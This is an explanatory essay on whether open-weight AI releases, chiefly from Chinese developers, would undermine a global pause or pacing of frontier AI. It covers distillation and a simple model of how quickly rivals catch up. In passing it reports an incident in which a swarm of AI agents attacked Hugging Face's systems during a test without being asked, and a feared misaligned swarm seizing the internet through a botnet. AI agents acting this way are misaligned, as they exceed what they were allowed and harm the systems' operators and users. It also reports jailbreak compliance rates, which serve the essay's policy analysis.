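# Open-weight AI releases from outside a global pause

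## What a pause would cover and who might stay outside it

A global pause on frontier AI would be an agreement among states, companies or both to stop training AI models beyond a set limit. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. No such pause is in force. A pause would bind only those who join it, and some of the world's strongest models come from developers who publish them for anyone to download. This problem is old, but it became more pressing in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies began to call for slower development.

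### Weights, and why publication is final

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an output. The developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and can also change it by training it further on material they choose.

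The leading models from OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are closed. The companies keep the weights private, and users send requests to their servers or to a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online. Many people call such models "open source", but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The developer may still keep its training data and code private.

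The difference between open-weight and hosted models matters most when someone wants to withdraw a model. In the early summer of 2026, the US government restricted several new American models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Both companies could do this because every request passed through machines that they or their licensed hosts controlled.

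Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, and from then on developers anywhere could download, run and adapt it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot cannot switch off those copies, which would still work if it deleted its own. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up about 2.8 terabytes. That is far too much for a home computer to run at any useful speed, but a handful of ordinary hard drives can store it and any cloud company can host it.

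A developer also can't supervise how people use a model they have downloaded, whereas the provider of a closed model can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them on their own machines and adjust the settings.

Developers still have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model on their own hardware. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that this could spread K3 to far more users than Moonshot could serve alone.

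### Halts, caps, pacing and delayed releases

People use "pause" loosely for at least four different things, and open-weight releases bear on each of them differently.

The simplest kind of pause is a halt, in which developers stop training models above some level, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, organised an open letter calling for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed. No company stopped, and Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives felt locked in a "race to the bottom". The campaign group PauseAI wants a halt by treaty, and says in its published answers, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that China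 must sign. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would cover only "superintelligent" AI but ban it permanently.

A training-compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train one model. An inspector can estimate this number from outside by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For example, ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. However, developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Moonshot claims that changes to K3's architecture and training raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent. That figure may be exaggerated, but if such gains continue, a fixed cap will permit stronger models every year.

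Pacing means slowing AI progress without stopping it. The term's current use comes largely from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. In a second part, published on 30 November, he proposed legislation. One proposal is a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Another proposal would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains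 in safety. Amodei prefers this to a compute cap, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, though he gives no numbers for the thresholds.

The last kind of restraint is delaying public release. The company keeps training models but withholds them or gives them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did when it limited its Mythos Preview model to organisations doing defensive security work. *America First*, by mtslive, observes that releasing new capabilities to the public more slowly may not slow progress much inside the companies. A delay therefore gives governments some time to prepare for new cyberattack tools, but does very little to address the concern that laboratories will build a system they cannot control.

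Only the last of the four covers publication. A treaty that limited only training would still let every signatory publish the weights of any model it had already trained, including its best.

### Who publishes strong open weights

Chinese companies lead in open-weight AI at the end of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose full weights were online by late November, is the largest open-weight model, according to the state newspaper People's Daily. The engineer Sebastian Raschka, who independently tracks models on one fixed index, ranked it first among open-weight models on 3 December, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the open-weight models he follows were two to six months behind closed ones at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

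DeepSeek, whose R1 model brought Chinese open weights to wide notice in early 2025, has the most heavily used model. In the second week of November, its V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. That was four times its volume two months earlier, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews and warnings to organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, publishes the weights of its MiMo series.

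Alibaba is the doubtful case. Its Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families, and in July the company said it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. In November it unveiled its latest flagship model without weights, probably the Qwen4-Max that OhmyNews says launched the same week. The change came weeks after China's commerce ministry drafted export limits on AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks, which may or may not be a coincidence.

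Outside China, Mistral in Paris has published weights since 2023, its first year. In the United States, Meta's Llama models made the practice respectable among large companies, and Raschka's list also includes Amazon's Ergo. OpenAI published two smaller open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its best models closed.

People around the world use these models. In July, Xinhua reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Xinhua is China's state news agency, but it took the figure from Hugging Face's own data.

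A developer is outside a pause if the agreement does not bind it, whatever its nationality. If the United States and China signed a treaty and France did not, Mistral would be outside. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei proposes, it would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, so an American company some way behind the leaders could publish its weights without any new duty. If the leading American laboratories made a private arrangement among themselves, every other company would be outside, including other American ones. A treaty that China signed would still leave some developers outside, though China gets most of the attention because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models today.

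### The pacing debate of 2026

Talk of a slowdown moved from campaigners to the AI companies in the summer. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a one-sentence letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,290 two days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

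The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but not yet for a slowdown. They went to Washington because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

A separate argument about open weights took place the same month. Shortly before the letter came out, Anthropic said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a statement that Willison quotes. It did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Several companies took part in both discussions.

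Amodei's September essay gave supporters of pacing AI development a plan. He considered it urgent partly because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, as AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (software that acts on its own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test without being asked to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and their companies then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek agreement with authoritarian states to the extent that compliance can be verified. He thought an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026),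 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the plan came from the company then winning the race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

The US government has moved less. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November. At the same meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the two men met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This part of the agenda is the most relevant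 to open weights, since developers can't recall published weights if later tests find a problem.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Neither account, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), includes a limit on training models or publishing their weights. Bessent said explicitly that the competition would continue. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese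 models. Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

Some members of Congress want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in late November for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Amodei (2026) rejects that course in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic, his company, has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, and they apply only to Anthropic.

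As of early December 2026, there is no general pause, no treaty and no shared limit on training, only voluntary measures at individual companies and a dialogue between two governments that both intend to win. Even under a real agreement, outside developers could still publish models that approach or pass the level at which the participants had stopped. How badly would that weaken the restraint, and would it do so through lost customers, dangerous capabilities in public hands, or governments that see no point in holding back alone? Would limits on training be enough, or would the participants also need a release commitment, meaning a promise not to publish the weights of models above a stated level, or not to publish them before stated tests?

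## The view that outside releases would defeat a pause

The case against pausing while others publish builds on a more general worry that if one side stops, a rival that continues will take the lead. Amodei shares this worry even though he wants a slowdown. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he brought up the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies, and called it "absolutely correct". In a passage from his September 2026 essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slow by more than that lead, he expects "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects", those tied to the Chinese Communist Party, to pull ahead.

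### Why a pause could last no longer than the lead

A slowdown uses up the participants' lead over outside developers. Suppose the participants are six months ahead, roughly where recent estimates put American companies, and an outside developer keeps advancing at its usual speed. If the participants halt, the outside developer catches up after six months. If they go at half speed, it catches up after twelve, when they have made only six months' progress. In both cases they have postponed the next dangerous capability by six months, and any further delay lets the outside developer reach it first. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so on his own premises today's lead is too short.

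Amodei therefore calls for both a slowdown and a wider lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. He believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, estimates that the lead could reach 12 to 24 months if the United States also stops Chinese companies from distilling American models on a large scale. That would be long enough for the delay Amodei has in mind. This argument assumes that outside developers keep their speed when the leaders slow down, which other analysts dispute.

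A pause favours whoever is behind, and people have made this complaint about American companies too. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla said he "80% suspect[ed]" that Musk had backed the six-month pause so that his companies could catch up.

American officials usually put the argument more bluntly. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology and was the White House's "AI czar" until March, said in June, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he was opposing an agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. If a review process would take too many months, a pause certainly would too. Trump wrote in September that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and that "the only one that is happy about it is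 China", as Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies* reported. Officials were wary of weakening the US lead, which Moonshot and other Chinese developers were already challenging, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*.

Even officials who want more oversight accept the premise. Treasury Secretary Bessent often pushes for more government scrutiny of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Yet The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes him as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

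Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that there are two ways to win in AI: reach superintelligence first, or own the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. He believes Amodei's plan threatens both, because tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model are incompatible with publishing weights. He expects American developers to stop publishing while Alibaba's Qwen, which users downloaded three billion times in six months, spreads through the developing world. His argument applies to any release rule that only the participants follow, even one short of a ban, because it would put their open-weight developers at a disadvantage to outside ones.

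Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She writes that the implicit answer was the larger the better, and Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". On that view the right moment to slow down may never come, because using up a small lead is too risky and even a large lead is still worth extending.

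### What publication adds to a rival's progress

The argument so far doesn't depend on published weights, since a rival that kept its best model on its own servers would catch up with the participants just as fast. To see what publication adds, suppose the participants stop at the level of Claude Mythos Preview and an outside developer matches it some months later. If that developer keeps its model closed, it still controls who uses it, and a worried government knows which company to pressure.

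If the developer publishes the weights, every state, company and criminal group with the hardware and skill to run the model gets it on the same day. Users can remove any safeguards, which may be weak to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past safeguards. American reference models complied with 8 percent, according to Anthropic.

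The developer also cannot undo the release by joining the pause later. If its government signs a year after the release, inspectors can stop its next training run, but the published model stays in use. The level of capability available to everyone can therefore only rise, so a pause agreed after slow negotiations starts from a worse position than one agreed quickly.

Another outside company that could never have trained a Mythos-level system can then download the published model and continue with post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a general model particular skills. This matters more than it did two years ago because frontier gains increasingly come from post-training. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Qian cites, estimates that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and projects that it will take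 55 percent by late 2026, while the share for pre-training, the earlier stage, falls from 67 percent to 7 percent. The company still has to pay for post-training, so publication probably does more to increase the number of developers near the paused level than the number who can pass it.

A government in the pause also has trouble keeping the model out of its territory. It can block a foreign website, but American cloud companies can host downloaded weights themselves, and DoorDash and Airbnb are already experimenting with Chinese models. Officials could forbid businesses to use such models, but Amodei argued in Anthropic's July statement on open weights that this would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Engineers at paused laboratories could also download a stronger outside model during the waiting period that Amodei proposes and use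 it to help build their next one, unless the rules forbade that too.

### Losing customers to outside models

Most companies do not need the best model for most of their work. An AI investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* said that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' queries and that the remaining 5 percent might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two can charge high prices because they keep releasing models that are better than the free ones. During a pause, their best models would stop improving while the free ones continued to improve.

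The price gap between closed and open-weight models is already wide. In July, the research firm Artificial Analysis found that a task in its tests cost an average of $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 on Kimi K3 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's most capable system, Hindustan Times reported. Competition between hosts lowers the price of open-weight models further. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest other provider charged $0.18.

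Customers have begun to move to Chinese models even without a pause. In May, OpenRouter users consumed about as many tokens from the top American laboratories as from the top Chinese ones. In June, use of the American laboratories' models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese laboratories' models tripled, which gave the Chinese laboratories about 64 percent of the combined total. The weeks when Fable was unavailable were a small trial of what a pause might do. Many companies reconsidered their dependence on one laboratory and tried open-weight alternatives, and Mozilla's chief technologist called the episode a "shot across the bow". The comparison is imperfect because those customers lost a product overnight, whereas in a pause they would keep the product they had as it became outdated.

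The OpenRouter figures probably exaggerate the loss. Use of American models still grew by two-thirds in a month, so the American companies were losing share of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter also serves developers who can easily switch between hundreds of models, and large companies with contracts are likely to move more slowly. Anthropic wrote in May that businesses had adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones.

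Outside developers would not receive all the revenue that participants in a pause lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that revenue lost by American laboratories would not necessarily flow to Chinese ones. Some of it would go to whoever hosts the models, and customers would keep some as savings. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. But whether a pause survives depends more on what the participants lose than on who gains. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. Their investors would object to losing customers even if a Chinese developer such as Moonshot earned nothing from it.

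### Three ways a pause can be undercut

The damage from an outside release depends on what the pause was for. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the basic purpose as giving developers enough time at each stage for the safety work needed to make sure that the systems they build next are not catastrophic. Amodei adds that today's models finally make such research useful. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He also wants time for the public to decide how society should use the technology.

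Another purpose is to give defenders a head start. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more Firefox security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Outside developers might only catch up with the paused level. If the participants stop at Mythos and someone later publishes a model that finds software vulnerabilities equally well, defenders lose their head start. There would still be time for safety research and for public debate about stronger systems, because nobody would yet have built anything stronger than the models the participants are studying. Some danger of losing control would also remain. Amodei fears a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, which he thinks could within 6 to 12 months take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A careless outsider who had only caught up could run such a swarm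 with published weights, but only if the participants had set the paused level high enough to make one possible.

Outside developers might also pass the paused level. The participants would then no longer have the most capable models, and the pause would have changed who builds the dangerous system without preventing it from being built. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's fear that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Safety researchers at the paused companies would be back where Amodei says they were in 2023, studying models much weaker than the ones that matter. If the outsider published its model, they could at least download and study it, but everyone else would have it too. The public would be debating systems that already existed.

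Finally, participants might quit because they expect one of these things to happen. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models faster and with less testing, and governments become reluctant to adopt safety policies. Quitting defeats every purpose of the pause, including the extra research time, which participants would keep if outsiders only caught up. Participants could also quit early. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot unveiled K3, which rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. This did not prove him wrong, since general benchmarks do not measure cyberattack skills, but a nervous government might quit without waiting for a comparison of those skills.

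Published weights can reassure participants as well as alarm them, because anyone can test a published model and see how close it comes to the paused level. When a rival keeps its best models secret, participants have to guess how capable they are, and are likely to overestimate them.

### How well the argument holds

Some of the danger from misuse of AI up to today's level would exist even without a pause. 80,000 Hours advises people who worry about the most powerful American AI to expect equally powerful Chinese AI about six months later. Sacks said in May that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. If these forecasts are right, such Chinese models will arrive whether or not American companies stop.

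Without a pause, banks and software makers can use a model about six months better than a Mythos-level one by the time the Mythos-level model is public. A pause would remove that lead and leave attackers and defenders with equal models. This could do a lot of harm in software, where defenders can use a stronger model to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Losing the lead may matter less in biology. Amodei worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while building defences takes years even in the best case, so a six-month lead would not help defenders much there.

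In the Anthropic statement, Amodei names as his primary concern an authoritarian government that builds stronger models than America's and uses them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. For this danger, he calls it "irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights". He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. If he is right, the length of a pause depends mainly on what China can train. A promise by every Chinese company to stop publishing models would reduce misuse and slow the loss of customers, but it would do little about the rival he fears most and would make that rival's progress harder for participants to see.

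Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he does not accept that a Chinese lead would bring military domination. He argues that a better model gives an army better drones only if the army has the factories, minerals, energy and trained units, and that a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other. He also thinks a very large American lead could be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This risk counts against Amodei's plan to buy time for pacing by widening the lead.

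Some people who make the race argument have not acted as if they believed it. Sacks said that every month counted, but as AI czar he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument's use against regulation to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Self-interest does not make the argument false, and Amodei's position is consistent, since he makes the argument while asking for stricter chip controls.

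"They will not stop" is a prediction about another government's choice, which depends partly on what that government fears. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models a race between two players. The model uses the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how uncertain it is that there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

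The case against a pause assumes that the country behind in AI will race to catch up. In the model, that country stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The model also leaves less room for agreement when the winner's advantage is larger, so slogans such as Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" make a deal harder if both sides believe them. The model doesn't show what Beijing fears, but it makes a rival's refusal to stop a reason to negotiate as well as a reason to race.

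There are some signs that China might negotiate. Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position, and in May Sacks himself thought the two countries could find common ground. Amodei thinks China might accept testing for biological weapons risks because that would serve its own interests. He is much less hopeful about an agreement to slow AI development as a whole, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. He therefore wants any agreement to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. Even under a sound agreement with Beijing, all the models that Chinese companies had already published would stay in circulation, and developers in countries that had not signed could keep improving them.

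## The view that outside developers would slow down too

How long a pause could last depends on how fast outside developers progress once the leaders slow down. In December 2026, ChinaTalk argued that Chinese laboratories would slow down too, because they owe much of their speed to the American companies ahead of them. On this view, an American slowdown would shrink the American lead without ending it, and the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

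ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping pace takes less effort. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

### What followers gain from the leaders

Distillation is the best-documented form of drafting. Frontier companies increasingly train their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a goal, such as solving a hard maths problem, until some succeed. This uses a great deal of computing power. A follower can skip much of it by training its own model on the finished model's recorded answers. DeepSeek trained one of its own small models on 800,000 examples produced by its strongest model, and the small model's score on a popular maths test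 rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the Senate in April that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, by September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits architectural changes.

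It is hard to tell how much these campaigns achieved. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but he calls the impact of the first three campaigns "very mixed". Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large improvements come from reinforcement learning, which followers have to do themselves. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils.

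Followers also learn which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1 and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 to train o1. But a follower that knows the method must still complete its own training run, which might take three months, and leaders copy followers too. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they cannot copy everything.

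Waiting also makes training materials cheaper. Frontier laboratories pay high prices for new expert data and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell the same materials more widely some months later at much lower prices. Qian adds that China's own industry for this kind of data is at a very early stage and that Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data. If the leaders paused, they would probably order fewer new environments, and followers would have less to buy later at the lower prices.

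Some knowledge leaks. Spies can steal research secrets or model weights, and researchers blog about promising techniques and share ideas at parties in San Francisco. Labs would produce fewer new secrets during a pause, but the pause would not protect the secrets they already have.

Chinese developers also depend on American chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, as Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

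Unlike the other channels, the supply of chips would not shrink if the leaders slowed down, and it might grow. American companies are so short of computing power that they buy whatever chips do not go to China. If they stopped their largest training runs and did not use the spare capacity to serve customers, more chips would be available for others to rent. A pause would therefore slow followers by reducing the supply of models and ideas, but governments would have to restrict chips separately.

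### How much drafting is worth

IFP has made the most careful estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but Epoch measures a lead of about seven. IFP estimates that distillation cuts the expected lead by about 6.5 months, or half, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

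These figures are consistent. A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months, and a fourfold increase to about six and a half. By the same rough rule, China would eventually fall just under three months further behind if it lost all its rented and smuggled chips, which make up about 45 percent of its supply.

The rule also supports ChinaTalk's claim that American laboratories could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than one might expect. Giving up half would set them back about three months, but it would also delay the next dangerous capability by only about three months. They would lose little ground mainly because the cut would do little to slow progress. To slow progress by a year, laboratories would have to give up more than nine-tenths of their computing power or stop it from growing.

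The estimate for distillation is weakly supported. IFP calibrated it on a few experiments, mainly those in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output. Epoch looked at the same experiments and found that distillation reduced the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude on a set of competition maths problems, but only severalfold on a test of graduate-level science. Very small models also learned much less. A distilled model with 32 billion active parameters scored 72.6 percent on a maths competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it, which is compatible with IFP's figure.

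Others have reached similar answers. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk tentatively estimates that all forms of drafting together are worth slightly more than 6.5 months, which would leave Chinese laboratories 13 to 14 months behind without them. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, so the lead without drafting could be longer.

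One large company, ByteDance, has tried to do without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because the technique could close the gap but would make the frontier hard to surpass. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. The company can afford to fall behind because it has other sources of revenue.

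### A simple model of catching up

Let L be the outside developers' lag in months, s their speed and p the participants' speed, both as shares of the pace before the pause. Each month the gap shrinks by s − p months of progress. If outside developers publish their models as soon as they are ready, public models reach the participants' level after

T = L / (s − p) months.

If s is no larger than p, they never reach it. With a lag of seven months, the formula gives these times:

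| Participants' speed (p) | Outside speed s = 1 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full halt) | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 0.25 | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 28 months | never |

The claim that a pause lasts no longer than the lead corresponds to the column for s = 1. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that s would be about 0.5 under a full halt. Chinese laboratories working alone would reach any given level about 14 months after the leaders, but because of drafting they are only seven months behind when the halt begins. They would therefore take 14 months to make seven months' progress.

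Assuming a constant speed is misleading, however, because the frontier would stop moving during a pause. Unless the participants withdrew their existing models from sale, followers could keep learning from them at nearly full speed until they matched them, perhaps after seven months. They would then have no better models to copy. Their own chips and research alone would have brought them only to the level the leaders had reached seven months before the halt, so they might make little progress until about month 14, when their own work caught up with what they had copied.

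On these assumptions, public models would match the paused level after about seven months and pass it after about 14 months. If the participants went at half speed instead of stopping, outside developers working alone would overtake them after about 28 months. By then, the slowdown would have delayed the participants' progress by 14 months, which is within the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants.

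The argument that outside developers would slow down too mostly addresses the fear that they would build something more dangerous than the pause's participants have. It is much less reassuring for defenders, who lose their head start once outsiders match the paused level.

The formula treats capability as one number, although a follower can be close in coding and far behind in other skills. It also takes the earlier pace as fixed, but frontier companies can use more copies of better models to speed up their own research, so their lead might have grown without a pause. Outside developers might also keep their best models private, in which case T would be the time until a rival reached the paused level, not the time until the public got a model that capable.

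### Delaying releases

ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if laboratories kept training and only delayed their releases. Suppose drafting is worth six months to Chinese companies, and American companies start holding each model for an extra six months. The Chinese companies would then learn from models that are six months older, and would lose roughly what drafting used to give them. The American lead in the best models would stay about the same and might grow. Epoch makes the related point that frontier laboratories could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, which would make it hard for followers to keep up through distillation.

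Customers, however, would see the gap narrow temporarily. If American companies released nothing new for six months and Chinese companies initially kept their speed, Chinese models' seven-month lag behind the best public model would shrink to about one month. Chinese companies would then slow down because they had no newer models to copy, and the gap would reopen when American releases resumed. In the meantime, free models would be nearly as good as anything on sale. A delay might therefore seriously reduce the leading companies' revenue even if it preserved the lead that matters to governments.

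### How far behind outside developers are

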